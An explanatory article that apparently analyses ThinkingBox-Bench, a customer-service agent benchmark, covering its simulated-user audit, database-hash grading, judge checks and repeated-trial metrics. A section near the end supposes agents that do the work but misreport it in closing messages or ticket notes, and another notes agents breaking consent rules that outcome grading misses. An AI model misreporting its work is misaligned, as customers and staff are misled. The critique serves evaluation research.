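In a failed trial of the missing fitness tracker task, which Li and colleagues publish in full, the rules work well at first and then badly. The agent asks for an email address, and the simulated user replies that it doesn't know. The agent then asks for other details, gets the order number and finds the ticket. It reports that the ticket is still open and offers to look into the shipment. The simulated user answers "Thanks, that solves it," although the package is still missing. Store policy requires the agent to put the ticket on hold, but it ends the conversation without doing so and fails. An undemanding user can therefore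 make a task harder as well as easier, since a real customer would probably have asked what happens next, which might have sent the agent back to the policy.

### How often it makes things up

Li and colleagues checked the simulated user's messages for claims it had no basis for. They selected 1,000 pairs of a task and a trial number, covering 433 tasks and split equally among the five companies. They then collected the conversation for each pair from 15 sets of runs, each with a different agent, which gave 15,000 conversations.

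In 5,843 of those conversations, GPT-5.4-mini wrote nothing, because the agent finished without needing a reply or passed up the chance to get one. In the other 9,157, it wrote 19,390 follow-up messages, about two per conversation.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, separately labeled every message. They called a message "ungrounded" if it contradicted the private facts or the earlier conversation, or if it made an unsupported claim that could affect the task. Such a claim might change which account the agent opens or whether the agent has permission to act. Harmless additions counted as "grounded".

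The judges agreed on all but 500 messages, which they debated for up to five rounds. The judge who favored "ungrounded" opened by identifying the disputed claim and explaining why it mattered. They settled 443 cases, most of them as grounded, and left 57 in dispute. In the end, 1,227 messages (6.33%) were ungrounded and 18,106 (93.38%) were grounded. Of the conversations with at least one follow-up, 9.77% contained an ungrounded message.

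Two people then reviewed 120 messages, 60 labeled grounded and 60 labeled ungrounded, without seeing the judges' decisions. Both confirmed all the grounded labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the ungrounded labels and the other only 30. The reviewers agreed with each other on 114 of the 120 messages, so one unusually lenient reviewer doesn't explain the low figures. After discussing their six disagreements, they accepted 34 of the ungrounded labels. The debates didn't clearly make the labels more accurate. The final labels matched the reviewers' joint decisions on 94 messages, while Claude Opus 5 alone had matched them on 96.

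If about half of all the ungrounded labels are right, the simulated user made a consequential false start of this kind in roughly 3% of its messages. The true rate could be higher, because with a sample of 60, up to 6% of the grounded labels could also be wrong.

The audit also did not count some breaches of the prompt. If the simulated user invented a fact and later repeated it, the repetition counted as grounded because the fact was already part of the conversation. Accepting a mistaken statement from the agent counted as grounded for the same reason. So did volunteering a private fact too early, although the tasks depend on agents having to ask. *UserProxyBench* (2026), an evaluation method for τ-bench tasks, applies the broader standard of whether the simulated user carried out the role the benchmark specified, and scores this separately from the agent's performance.

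### Differences between agents

GPT-5.4-mini played the user under the same prompt in all 15 sets of runs, but the share of ungrounded messages varied widely. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for 1,000 conversations per agent, with the number of ungrounded messages calculated from their percentages:

| Agent | Follow-up messages | Ungrounded messages | Share ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
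| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,539 | 6 | 0.39% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1,072 | 12 | 1.12% |
| Grok-4.3 | 1,500 | 19 | 1.27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 527 | 9 | 1.71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,034 | 21 | 2.03% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2,762 | 60 | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,332 | 45 | 3.38% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1,292 | 62 | 4.80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,481 | 85 | 5.74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 594 | 40 | 6.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 78 | 6.77% |
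| o3-pro | 1,689 | 120 | 7.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512 | 53 | 10.35% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 1,635 | 314 | 19.20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,269 | 303 | 23.88% |

The paper doesn't explain the variation. Some agents may ask more often for details that the private block doesn't contain, which gives the simulated user more occasions to invent an answer. If so, the simulated user is less reliable for some agents than for others, even though the same model plays it every time. Whether this is unfair is debatable, since real customers also give worse answers to confusing questions.

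The differences are large enough to affect close comparisons. Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.4 by 1.14 points on the benchmark. If every ungrounded message had turned a pass into a failure, GPT-5.4 would have lost about five points and Opus 5 about one. Correcting for this would reverse their order, even if half the labels were wrong. This is a worst case, because many of these messages may have made no difference and a few may have helped the agent. Large gaps are less likely to be reversed. Even under the same assumption, Mistral-Large-3 would remain about 30 points behind Opus 5.

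The audit can't show how much of this happened. The human reviewers saw an average of four ungrounded labels per agent, too few to tell whether the judges made more mistakes with some agents than with others. Li and colleagues also don't report how often trials with an ungrounded message passed. That figure would be hard to interpret, because difficult tasks may lead to longer conversations, which give the simulated user more chances to invent something. A better test would replace the ungrounded message with a correct one, rerun the conversation from that point and compare the results. The audit also leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, two of the seven highest-scoring models in the paper's main table.

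### Compared with real customers

Even when it follows its prompt perfectly, the simulated user is easier to deal with than many people. Li and colleagues designed it not to misremember facts, change its goal or stop cooperating, however badly the agent performs. In the published trial of the late stand mixer, the customer is angry only in the fixed opening message. When the agent asks for an order number or email address, the simulated user supplies both in one calm sentence. It also can't act outside the conversation, so the bank employee with the faulty Wi-Fi can promise to restart a laptop but can't restart it and report what happened.

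Two studies from 2026 measured the difference this makes by putting real people in the customer's role in τ-bench, the earlier benchmark that ThinkingBox most resembles. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative than the people and varied less. They tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they usually changed course without objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

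They also scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled real users. The score combined the model's behavior, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-5-mini, an older model from the same family as ThinkingBox's simulated user, scored 71.5. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, which agrees with a 2025 finding by Naous and colleagues.

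The effect on success rates was smaller than those scores might suggest. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and with people. The gap was about 10 points for GPT-5-mini, compared with about 8 points between one group of people and another.

One problem found with simulated users is that they give everything away at the start. ThinkingBox prevents this with a fixed opening message and a rule against volunteering facts. But nothing in its prompt makes the user object when an agent goes wrong.

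Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 retail tasks on which its success rate with a simulated user ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The differences were larger, and went in both directions, when tasks were grouped by their success rate in simulation. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. On tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Chance explains some of this last difference, since each task had only five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time.

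The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real participants misunderstood instructions, followed them only in part or left things out. ThinkingBox-Bench scores are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent recovers from a customer's mistakes. They also can't show whether the agent serves some customers worse than others. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

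### The choice of user model

A different simulated user might also produce different scores. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That range is wider than the gap between first and fifth place on ThinkingBox-Bench. But they tested only one agent, and a simulated user who helped every agent equally would raise the scores without changing the ranking.

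The ranking would change if some agents worked better with a particular user model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this concern because GPT-5.4-mini belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, one of the top two agents. The two might phrase things similarly, which would make misunderstandings less likely. The available evidence doesn't show a clear advantage for agents paired with a related user model. GPT-4o did no better with GPT-4o as its customer (67.8%) than with most of the alternatives. In Li and colleagues' audit, all four OpenAI agents had a higher share of ungrounded messages than the overall average, which would more likely lower their scores than raise them.

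Running the same agents with a second user model would test this directly. Microsoft's software lets developers choose the user model separately from the agent, and the team used another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Chat, as the simulated user when it trained agents. But every ThinkingBox-Bench score in the paper comes from conversations with GPT-5.4-mini, and Li and colleagues leave the comparison to future work.

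## How the database state decides success

The quiet-room task ends with two checks. One compares the hotel company's records with the golden state. In the other, a language model answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's closing message. The agent succeeds only if it passes both checks.

### The quiet-room test

The guest, Marcus Reid, has a booking for October 7, 2025, and already has an open ticket about his request. Microsoft's August post gives the values that the task requires, and Li and colleagues publish a run in which GPT-5.4 passed:

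| | Before the run | Required, according to Microsoft's post | After GPT-5.4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special requests on the booking | None | Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines | quiet room |
| Ticket status | Open | Solved | Solved |
| Resolution on the ticket | None listed | Modification completed | Modification completed |

The first row looks like a mismatch, but the run passed, probably because of how the grader treats free text (discussed below).

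ThinkingBox compares the databases by their hashes. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from data of any length. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different one. The software calculates one hash from the records the agent left and another from the golden state. If the hashes match, the two sets of records are almost certainly identical.

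If the hashes differ, the software lists the rows and fields that don't match. In one failed trial at the bank, it found 12 rows in the table of employees' access rights where the golden state has 13, and five support tickets instead of six. The list helps a developer find out what went wrong but doesn't affect the verdict.

The database records can't show whether the agent told Marcus that the hotel doesn't guarantee a quiet room. To check this, ThinkingBox gives the agent's final message to a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, with one question: "Does the response say the preference is subject to availability?" GPT-5.4 had written that the hotel would do its best but couldn't guarantee the room in advance. A program searching for the words "subject to availability" would have rejected that message, even though it means the same thing.

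GPT-5.4 had already given Marcus this warning in its first reply. In the test Microsoft shows, the judge receives only the final message, so an agent that gave the warning early and didn't repeat it would fail.

Li and colleagues use such questions in 30 tasks, 15 at the hotel company and 15 at the bank. They add one only when the agent must communicate something, or keep something confidential, and the records can't show whether it did. For example, some hotel tasks forbid the agent to reveal a hotel's confidential classification. If the judge reads only the last message in these tasks too, it would miss a disclosure made earlier in the conversation.

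The team chose these 30 tasks without looking at any model's answers. It reports no test of the judge's accuracy on them, but they make up only about 6% of the benchmark. If the judge were wrong in one out of ten trials on these tasks, a model's overall score would move by at most 0.6 points.

### One failed check fails the trial

Li and colleagues write the verdict as a product:

V(x, ρ) = c₁(s_T, e, ρ) × c₂(s_T, e, ρ) × … × c_m(s_T, e, ρ).

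Here x is the task, ρ is the full record of what the agent saw and did, s_T is the final state, and e stands for the side effects. Each c is one of the task's m checks and equals 1 if the check holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The quiet-room task multiplies two scores, one from the database comparison and one from a judge that checks for the warning. An agent that leaves the right records and gives the warning passes with 1 × 1 = 1, but if it omits the warning it gets 1 × 0 = 0. In the 477 tasks without a judge, only the database comparison counts.

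This rule gives no partial credit. Microsoft's November 6 post, *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, gives an example from the $1,450 room change that needs a manager's approval. After further training, Qwen3.8-27B left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 trials, but in one trial the records didn't match the golden state because they lacked a required tag.

A missing tag therefore counts as much against an agent as an unauthorized refund. That is defensible if the question is how often an agent handles a request perfectly, and a tag can be important when staff use it to find urgent cases. But a manager deciding whether to deploy an agent would want to know how many of its failures were missing tags and how many were unauthorized refunds, and Li and colleagues don't sort failures by the harm they would do.

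### Any route, but no extra changes

GPT-5.4 began the quiet-room task by searching the company's policy documents twice. It then asked Marcus for his booking reference and email address, looked up four records at once, and updated the booking and the ticket together. Any other steps that left the same records in the database would also have passed.

The comparison covers the whole database, so it also catches extra changes. A second ticket about the quiet room would add a row that the golden state doesn't have. If the agent added the request to another guest's booking, Marcus's booking would be missing a change and the other booking would have an unwanted one. Task writers don't have to predict such mistakes, because any difference from the golden state counts against the agent.

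Checking only individual fields catches fewer unwanted changes. Microsoft's August post also shows a simpler test that checks only the special request and the ticket's status and resolution. An agent could pass that test even if it also cancelled another guest's stay.

The final records don't always show whether the agent worked safely. GPT-5.4 sent its two updates in one batch, so it marked the ticket as solved, with a note that it had added the request, before it knew whether the booking system had accepted the change. The change went through and the run passed, as it would have if the agent had waited for confirmation. If the booking system had returned an error, the ticket would have contained a false statement until the agent corrected it.

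Comparing final records can also miss when an agent breaks a rule about asking first. Suppose a policy requires the guest's consent before a cancellation, but the agent cancels the booking and asks afterward. If the guest agrees, the records look the same as if the agent had asked in time. Li and colleagues criticize tests of tool calls for missing this same mistake. ThinkingBox lets developers write checks on the order of calls, but the team removed tasks with such checks from the benchmark.

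*Willful Disobedience*, a Microsoft paper, addresses this weakness with AgentPex, an AI tool that checks an agent's whole run against the instructions it received. On 424 runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex found rule violations that scoring by outcome had missed. ThinkingBox-Bench scores outcomes similarly, so its passing runs probably contain some violations too.

In a few cases, the order of steps may affect the verdict, because the ticket system gives new and updated tickets different fixed times. Taylor Brooks's ticket has both times because GPT-5.4 opened it before upgrading the membership. An agent that upgraded the membership first could create a ticket already marked as solved, which would never receive the update time. If the golden state includes that time, as it does in the fitness tracker task, this agent would fail even though its ticket had the right status.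 That failure would be fair if the retailer's rules require agents to open a ticket before they act.

The hotel's bookings also contain a history of changes. GPT-5.4's update added one entry, while an agent that entered the wrong request and then corrected it would add two. If the comparison includes this history, that agent would fail even though the guest gets the right room.

### Free text in an exact comparison

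Agents write many of these records in their own words, so an exact match should be almost impossible. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote a note of more than 70 words on Marcus's ticket, giving the booking reference and arrival date, summarizing the policy on room preferences, and explaining that it had reused an existing ticket. No task author could have predicted that text, and a difference of one comma would change the hash.

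ThinkingBox must therefore leave such text out, or replace it with standard text, before it calculates the hashes. Li and colleagues don't describe this step, but their examples indicate that it has to cover ticket descriptions and subject lines. The agent writes the description itself in all five passing runs that they publish, and it also writes the subject line in the three where it opens a new ticket.

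Fields with a fixed set of values count toward success. The agent in the fitness tracker task failed because it left the ticket open when the golden state had it on hold. Tags also count, as the hotel example shows.

The special request on Marcus's booking is harder to classify. Microsoft's post and the published run have the same booking and ticket numbers, so they describe the same task. But the post shows a check for the full phrase about elevators and ice machines, which GPT-5.4's "quiet room" would have failed, so that check can't have graded the run.

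Microsoft most likely simplified the example for its post, where it calls the test a compact form and also words the guest's opening message differently. The golden state may contain "quiet room", or the grader may ignore the wording of special requests, as it must for ticket descriptions. Neither the paper nor the posts settle the question.

If the golden state requires exactly "quiet room", an agent that asks Marcus what he means and records "quiet room away from the elevators" fails even though it was thorough. If the grader doesn't check the wording, an agent could record the opposite of what Marcus wants and still pass.

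In the published run, Marcus's customer profile describes him as a light sleeper who prefers rooms away from elevators. GPT-5.4 read the profile but didn't add this detail to the booking. The run passed even though the hotel might still give Marcus a room beside the elevator.

### What simpler graders would accept

To find out how much the database comparison adds, Li and colleagues went back to 121,680 trials by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed. They calculated how many of these failures would have passed three simpler graders, none of which looks at the final records:

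| What the simpler grader requires | Failed trials it would accept | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| A final message with the completion marker and no question | 67,763 | 84.86% |
| Also at least one call to a tool that changes records | 64,586 | 80.88% |
| Also no explicit error in the last tool response | 53,697 | 67.24% |

Even the strictest of the three graders would accept about two-thirds of the failed trials. If it also accepted all 41,827 trials that passed the full test, 56% of the trials it approved would be failures. That percentage would be higher if it rejected any of the passing trials.

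The full test also recorded what was wrong in the failed trials:

| Finding | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The final database's hash differs from the golden one | 98.95% |
| A field has the wrong value | 77.61% |
| A collection, such as a table, has the wrong number of entries | 56.99% |
| The records contain an unintended extra change | 43.30% |
| A required change is missing | 25.36% |

One trial can appear in several rows. For example, an agent that updates the wrong booking makes an extra change and leaves out a required one.

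The first row also puts an upper limit on how many failures the judge model alone caused. Only 838 failed trials had no hash mismatch, and some of these may have been technical failures. The 12 models made 7,200 attempts at the 30 tasks with a judge, so the judge overturned an otherwise correct result in at most about 12% of them.

These figures are good evidence against trusting an agent just because it finishes politely and its last tool call succeeds. They are weaker evidence against more capable graders, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose weak ones. A strong language model that read the policy and every tool result would catch many of the same failures. In the fitness tracker run, for instance, the transcript shows that the agent never updated the ticket.

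The study also assumes that the golden state is always right. If some trials failed over a missing tag or an unusually strict time stamp requirement, a simpler grader that accepted them might not have been badly wrong. The 12 models also passed only about a third of their trials on average, and with better agents, failures would make up a smaller share of the trials that a simple grader approves.

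### Agents that do the work and misreport it

The most serious objection to this way of grading is that nothing checks the final message in 477 of the tasks. If GPT-5.4 had upgraded Taylor's account correctly but then written that the upgrade had failed, the trial would still have passed. Taylor might have signed up again or called the store to complain. In an insurance task, a customer might wrongly believe they had no coverage.

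The problem probably extends to the notes agents leave on tickets. If the comparison ignores ticket descriptions, an agent can set every status correctly and write a false account of what it did. The next employee to open the ticket would rely on that account.

ThinkingBox scores agents on whether they leave the right records. An agent that claims to have done work it hasn't done fails because the records are wrong, but an agent that does the work and describes it wrongly can pass. A company therefore can't assume that a high-scoring agent keeps its customers correctly informed.

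Li and colleagues acknowledge this but accept it so that the main score depends very little on a judge model, whose decisions would vary.

The paper's audit of the simulated user supports this concern. When AI judges reported that the simulated user had invented something, human reviewers confirmed only about half of the reports. A judge that made similar mistakes with final messages would fail many agents that had reported their work accurately.

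But the judge could check only whether a message says that Taylor's membership is active, which is much easier than deciding whether a claim has any basis in a long conversation. The team could also publish a separate score for accurate reporting and leave the main verdict unchanged, so that judge errors would affect only the separate score.

Nobody knows how much difference such a score would make. Li and colleagues classify causes only for failed trials, so they have no figure for how often the agent misinformed the user in trials that passed. The closing messages in the five passing trials they published are broadly accurate, but all five come from GPT-5.4. Microsoft's November post includes a general warning that checks are "only as complete as their specifications".

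### Earlier tests that compare records

ThinkingBox-Bench takes its basic design from τ-bench, including the way it compares records. τ-bench hashes the final database and compares the result with the hash of the correct database, which it produces by running a prepared list of actions on a fresh copy. ThinkingBox also takes the pass^k measure of repeated success from τ-bench.

Li and colleagues don't explain why they rate τ-bench's side-effect checks as only partial. The rating seems harsh, because τ-bench compares the whole database, so an unwanted change to another customer's order also makes a trial fail.

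ThinkingBox differs more clearly from τ-bench in the kind of work it tests. τ-bench's tools mostly take structured values, so the database comparison rarely involves free text. For example, a shopper who cancels an order has to give one of two fixed reasons. ThinkingBox adds support tickets with long written notes, as well as requests that involve several business systems. It also has about three times as many tasks.

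The two benchmarks also check messages differently. τ-bench searches the agent's messages for required values, such as a price. This search takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same messages, but it works poorly for a requirement like the quiet-room warning, which an agent can phrase in many ways. ThinkingBox's judge can handle different phrasings but may make mistakes.

τ²-bench goes further than ThinkingBox in one respect, because its simulated users can act as well as talk. In its telecom tasks, a customer changes settings on a simulated phone while the agent gives instructions.

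In AppWorld, agents operate the simulated apps by writing code, and the tests accept different solutions. But AppWorld has no customer to question, so the agent doesn't have to find out what a vague request means.

Agent-Diff, from February 2026, applies a similar idea to business software. It compares the records before and after a run and checks the differences against the changes the task calls for. Such a test can require a message to contain a certain word without specifying the rest of its text. ThinkingBox's comparison with a single golden state is simpler to apply to hundreds of tasks but allows less variation. This is partly why ThinkingBox leaves out tasks with several defensible outcomes.

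### Grading faults in τ-bench

A benchmark that compares the final database with a correct one can pass an agent that did nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In many of these tasks, a passenger asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a basic economy ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does.

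ThinkingBox-Bench's reviewers had to make sure that an agent couldn't pass any task by doing nothing. In the published examples, even a refusal can require a change to the records. When the HorizonShield customer can't prove her identity, the agent must withhold the insurance card but leave a pending ticket. In the $1,450 room change, the agent must keep the booking as it is and add the right tag.

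The paper doesn't report a score for an agent that does nothing, which would be an easy way to confirm that the rule worked. Results from the weakest model, MiniMax-M2.5, give some indirect evidence that it did. The model averaged only 1.63 record-changing calls per trial, the fewest of the 18 models. If doing nothing were enough on many tasks, it should have passed some of them by accident, but it passed only three of the 507 tasks even once. This isn't conclusive, because some of its trials may have failed for technical reasons.

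ThinkingBox is more exposed to another fault, in which a legitimate solution doesn't match the golden state. Anthropic described a case from τ²-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, and the correct response under the benchmark was to refuse. Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed, but the trial counted as a failure.

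ThinkingBox would fail an agent that found a valid solution its checks didn't allow for. The reviewers read transcripts to look for checks that reject good work, but they could only find solutions some model had already tried. A stronger model might later find one they never saw.

Such a fault would probably show up as a task that a strong model fails every time. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 tasks in all 20 trials, but Kimi-K3 passed at least 75 of those at least once, so their golden states are reachable. Opus 5 may keep making the same mistakes on these tasks, or it may follow a reasonable reading of the policy that the task writers didn't have in mind. The scores don't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to read the failed runs alongside the policies.

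## What twenty runs per task measure

One trial can't show whether an agent always handles a task correctly or gets it right half the time. Microsoft therefore uses 20 trials of each task to calculate three measures for each model: pass@1, pass@20 and pass^20.

### The three measures

Let n be the number of a task's 20 trials that a model passes. Pass@1 is the average of n/20 over all tasks, which equals the share of all 10,140 trials that the model passes. It estimates how often the model would succeed at a task on a single attempt.

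Pass@k estimates the chance of at least one pass in k attempts. Each task contributes

1 − C(20 − n, k) / C(20, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k trials picked at random from the 20 are all failures. Suppose a model passes a task in 10 of its 20 trials. Two trials picked at random both fail with a probability of 45/190, or about 24%, so the task contributes 76% to pass@2. When k is 20, there is only one way to pick the trials, and pass@20 is simply the share of tasks with at least one pass.

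Li and colleagues take this formula from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write computer programs. Retrying is easy in that field, because a developer can test 20 candidate programs, keep one that works and delete the others. ThinkingBox can also start again after a failure, but a company whose agent has refunded the wrong customer can't, and may not notice the mistake. A high pass@20 is therefore good evidence that a model can find the right outcome, but weak evidence that a company could rely on the model.

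Pass^k, a metric from τ-bench, is the chance that a model passes a task on all k attempts, averaged over all tasks. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate on a task is θ, its chance of passing all k is θ^k.

Kundu describes the aim as finding out whether agents can succeed "twenty times in a row". Each task's 20 runs repeat the same request, but a real help desk's next 20 requests would mostly be different. Claude Opus 5 passes 66.50% of its trials, so it would pass 20 tasks picked at random from the benchmark only about once in 3,500 tries. Its pass^20 is far higher because it tends to pass the same tasks each time.

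### What a perfect record proves

Even a low failure rate makes a run of 20 passes unlikely:

| True success rate on a task | Chance of 20 passes in a row |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 80% | 1% |

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time might seem dependable to its users, but it will usually fail at least once in 20 trials. An agent can therefore have a low pass^20 even if it succeeds in most trials.

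An agent that passes all 20 trials of a task could still fail it about 14% of the time. With a true success rate of 86%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing every trial, so a perfect record supports, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 86%. Demonstrating a rate above 95% with the same confidence would take 59 passes in a row, and a rate above 99% would take 299. By the same reasoning, a model that never passes a task in 20 trials could have a true success rate as high as 14%.

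Some models that pass a task in all 20 trials also do so by luck. A model with a true success rate of 85% on each of 100 tasks would pass about four of them in all 20 trials.

### Two formulas for pass^20

Nobody knows a model's true success rate on a task, so pass^20 has to be estimated from the 20 trials. The two ways to do this give noticeably different results.

The formula from τ-bench is C(n, k) / C(20, k), where n is the number of trials the model passed on a task. When k is 20, a task scores 1 if the model passed every trial and 0 otherwise, so pass^20 is the share of tasks the model passed all 20 times.

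Li and colleagues instead use what they call a plug-in estimator, which puts the observed pass rate in place of the true one:

(n/20)^20.

A perfect record still earns 1, but 19 passes earn 0.358, 18 earn 0.122 and 17 earn 0.039. Ten passes earn about one millionth.

ThinkingBox uses the plug-in formula because the strict one gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k passes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. But when k is 20, the plug-in formula hardly helps with those tasks, since a task with five passes scores less than a trillionth. Nearly all the increase in score comes from tasks with 17 to 19 passes, which are fairly easy for the model.

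The plug-in formula also gives results that are too high on average, a bias Li and colleagues acknowledge. If a task has a true success rate of 95%, the chance of 20 passes in a row is 36%. Over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the model would have a perfect record in 36% of them, so the strict formula would be right on average. The plug-in formula would give the same credit for those repetitions but add partial credit for the ones with 19 or 18 passes, which would raise its average to 52%.

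GPT-5.4's pass^20 is 25.25% in Microsoft's August post and 30.62% in the current paper, but only the formula has changed. The August figure is the number of tasks with a perfect record, 128, divided by all 507 tasks. In the current paper, the number of such tasks is still 128.

Claude Opus 5's reported pass^20 of 47.53% doesn't seem to follow the new plug-in formula, although the caption names that estimator. Opus 5 passed all 20 trials on 241 of the 507 tasks, which is already 47.53%. With the plug-in formula, even one more task with 15 to 19 passes would have raised the figure to at least 47.54%. Opus 5 passed another 160 tasks in some but not all trials, with an average of 12 passes each, and it would be very surprising if none of them had reached 15.

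GPT-6 Astra's published figure, 46.89%, is higher than its strict share of 45.56%, so it includes partial credit. As a result, Opus 5 leads Astra by only 0.64 points in the paper's column, but by almost two points when only perfect records count. The all-20 count, the number of tasks a model passed in every recorded trial, avoids this problem and is the better basis for comparison.

### Similar averages, different patterns

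These are the counts for the seven models with the highest averages in Li and colleagues' table. The middle column is what remains of the 507 tasks after subtracting the other two counts:

| Model | Passed in all 20 trials | Passed in some trials | Passed in none | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 241 | 160 | 106 | 66.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 231 | 129 | 147 | 58.31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 128 | 334 | 45 | 65.36% |
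| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 102 | 347 | 58 | 59.19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 358 | 67 | 61.91% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68 | 408 | 31 | 57.37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 415 | 54 | 51.70% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra's results vary less from run to run. Astra passes 231 tasks in all twenty runs and fails 147 every time. Kimi-K3 passes all but 31 tasks at least once, the most of any model, but passes only 68 every time. Tasks passed every time account for 78% of Astra's passing runs and 23% of Kimi-K3's.

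Two imaginary agents show how this can happen. One always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. The other has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent's pass@20 and pass^20 are also 50%. In 20 runs, the second agent will almost certainly pass every task at least once, but its chance of passing any given task all 20 times is about one in a million. Pass@1 depends only on the average success rate, while pass^20 also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. Astra is closer to the first agent and Kimi-K3 to the second.

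Each of the seven models succeeds in 50% to 65% of its trials on the tasks it passes only sometimes. The models differ much more in how many such tasks they have, with 334 for GPT-5.4 and 160 for Opus 5. This is why Opus 5 can have nearly twice as many tasks with no failed trials as GPT-5.4, although its average is only about one point higher.

Astra's pattern could be more useful to a company than Kimi-K3's if it held for the company's own requests. The company could test which kinds of request the model handles every time, assign those to the agent and send the rest to its staff. With Kimi-K3, most kinds of request would succeed only some of the time, so the company would have to check the work each time.

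However, Kimi-K3's failures may be easier to reduce, because it already reaches the right outcome some of the time. Qwen3.8-27B has a similar pattern, and Jaloza, Kundu and Milletari report that further training raised the number of tasks it passed in all 20 runs from 38 to 107. At least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed are possible, since Kimi-K3 passed each of them at least once.

The all-20 counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and o3-pro should be read with some caution, because they may be left over from an earlier version of the paper. All three models' averages changed between that version and the current one, but their all-20 counts stayed exactly the same. This is oddest for Opus 4.6. Its average fell by almost six points and the number of tasks it never passed rose from 152 to 222, yet the number it passed in all 20 runs is 70 in both versions. GPT-5.4's figures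 match in both versions, and Opus 5, Astra and Kimi-K3 don't appear in the earlier one.

### Why the same task passes once and fails the next time

Every trial of a task starts the same way, so differences between trials come mainly from the two language models, the agent (run at a temperature of 1.0) and the simulated user (run at 0.3). Li and colleagues therefore describe the repeated trials as a test of how well an agent handles a range of conversations.

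The agent's own choices probably account for more of the variation than the simulated user does. In 39% of the conversations in the audit of the simulated user, the user sent nothing after the fixed opening, so its wording couldn't have affected the result. In the other conversations, both the agent and the simulated user could have contributed, and the published scores don't separate their effects. A researcher could separate them by giving the agent the same recorded replies in every trial, at least until the agent asked a question that the recording didn't cover.

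Lowering the agent's temperature would probably make it more consistent, but not necessarily more successful. A task it passes in only a few runs might become one it passes in all 20 if the model's most likely choice is right at every step, or one it never passes if that choice is wrong. The all-20 count could therefore rise while pass@20 fell. The published counts were measured at a temperature of 1.0, so a company that runs the models at another setting might see a different pattern.

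Li and colleagues couldn't confirm the Claude models' settings in the HumanEval+ programming experiment, so Opus 5 may have run at a lower temperature than intended on ThinkingBox-Bench, which could explain some of its consistency. There is less reason to doubt Astra's result, since its five programs for a HumanEval+ task were rarely identical.

### How certain the scores are

Li and colleagues calculate margins of error with a task-cluster bootstrap. It draws 507 tasks at random from the original set of 507, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps all 20 results for each task drawn. It then recalculates the score and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the confidence interval. The pass@1 interval is 62.78% to 70.20% for Opus 5 and 62.22% to 68.50% for GPT-5.4, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model has the higher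 average.

The method draws whole tasks because 20 trials of one task largely repeat the same information. Treating Opus 5's 10,140 trials as independent would have given a margin of error of about 0.9 points, instead of the correct figure of about 3.7.

For the same reason, repeating the trials does little to sharpen the average. The variance of pass@1 is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / number of tasks.

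More trials reduce only the variance within a task, which for Opus 5 makes up at most about 2% of the total. Opus 5's standard error, a measure of the typical error in a score, is 1.91 points, and it would have been about 2.1 with one trial per task. A team that wanted only an average score could therefore run each task once and spend the rest of its budget on new tasks. The other 19 trials are worth running because they show which tasks a model passes reliably.

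The interval for Opus 5's share of perfect records runs from 43.21% to 51.84%, or about 22 tasks either way. Opus 5 leads Astra by 10 tasks, which is well within that margin, and GPT-5.4 by 113, which is far outside it. The intervals show how much a score might change with a different set of similar tasks.

### Repeated runs on other tests

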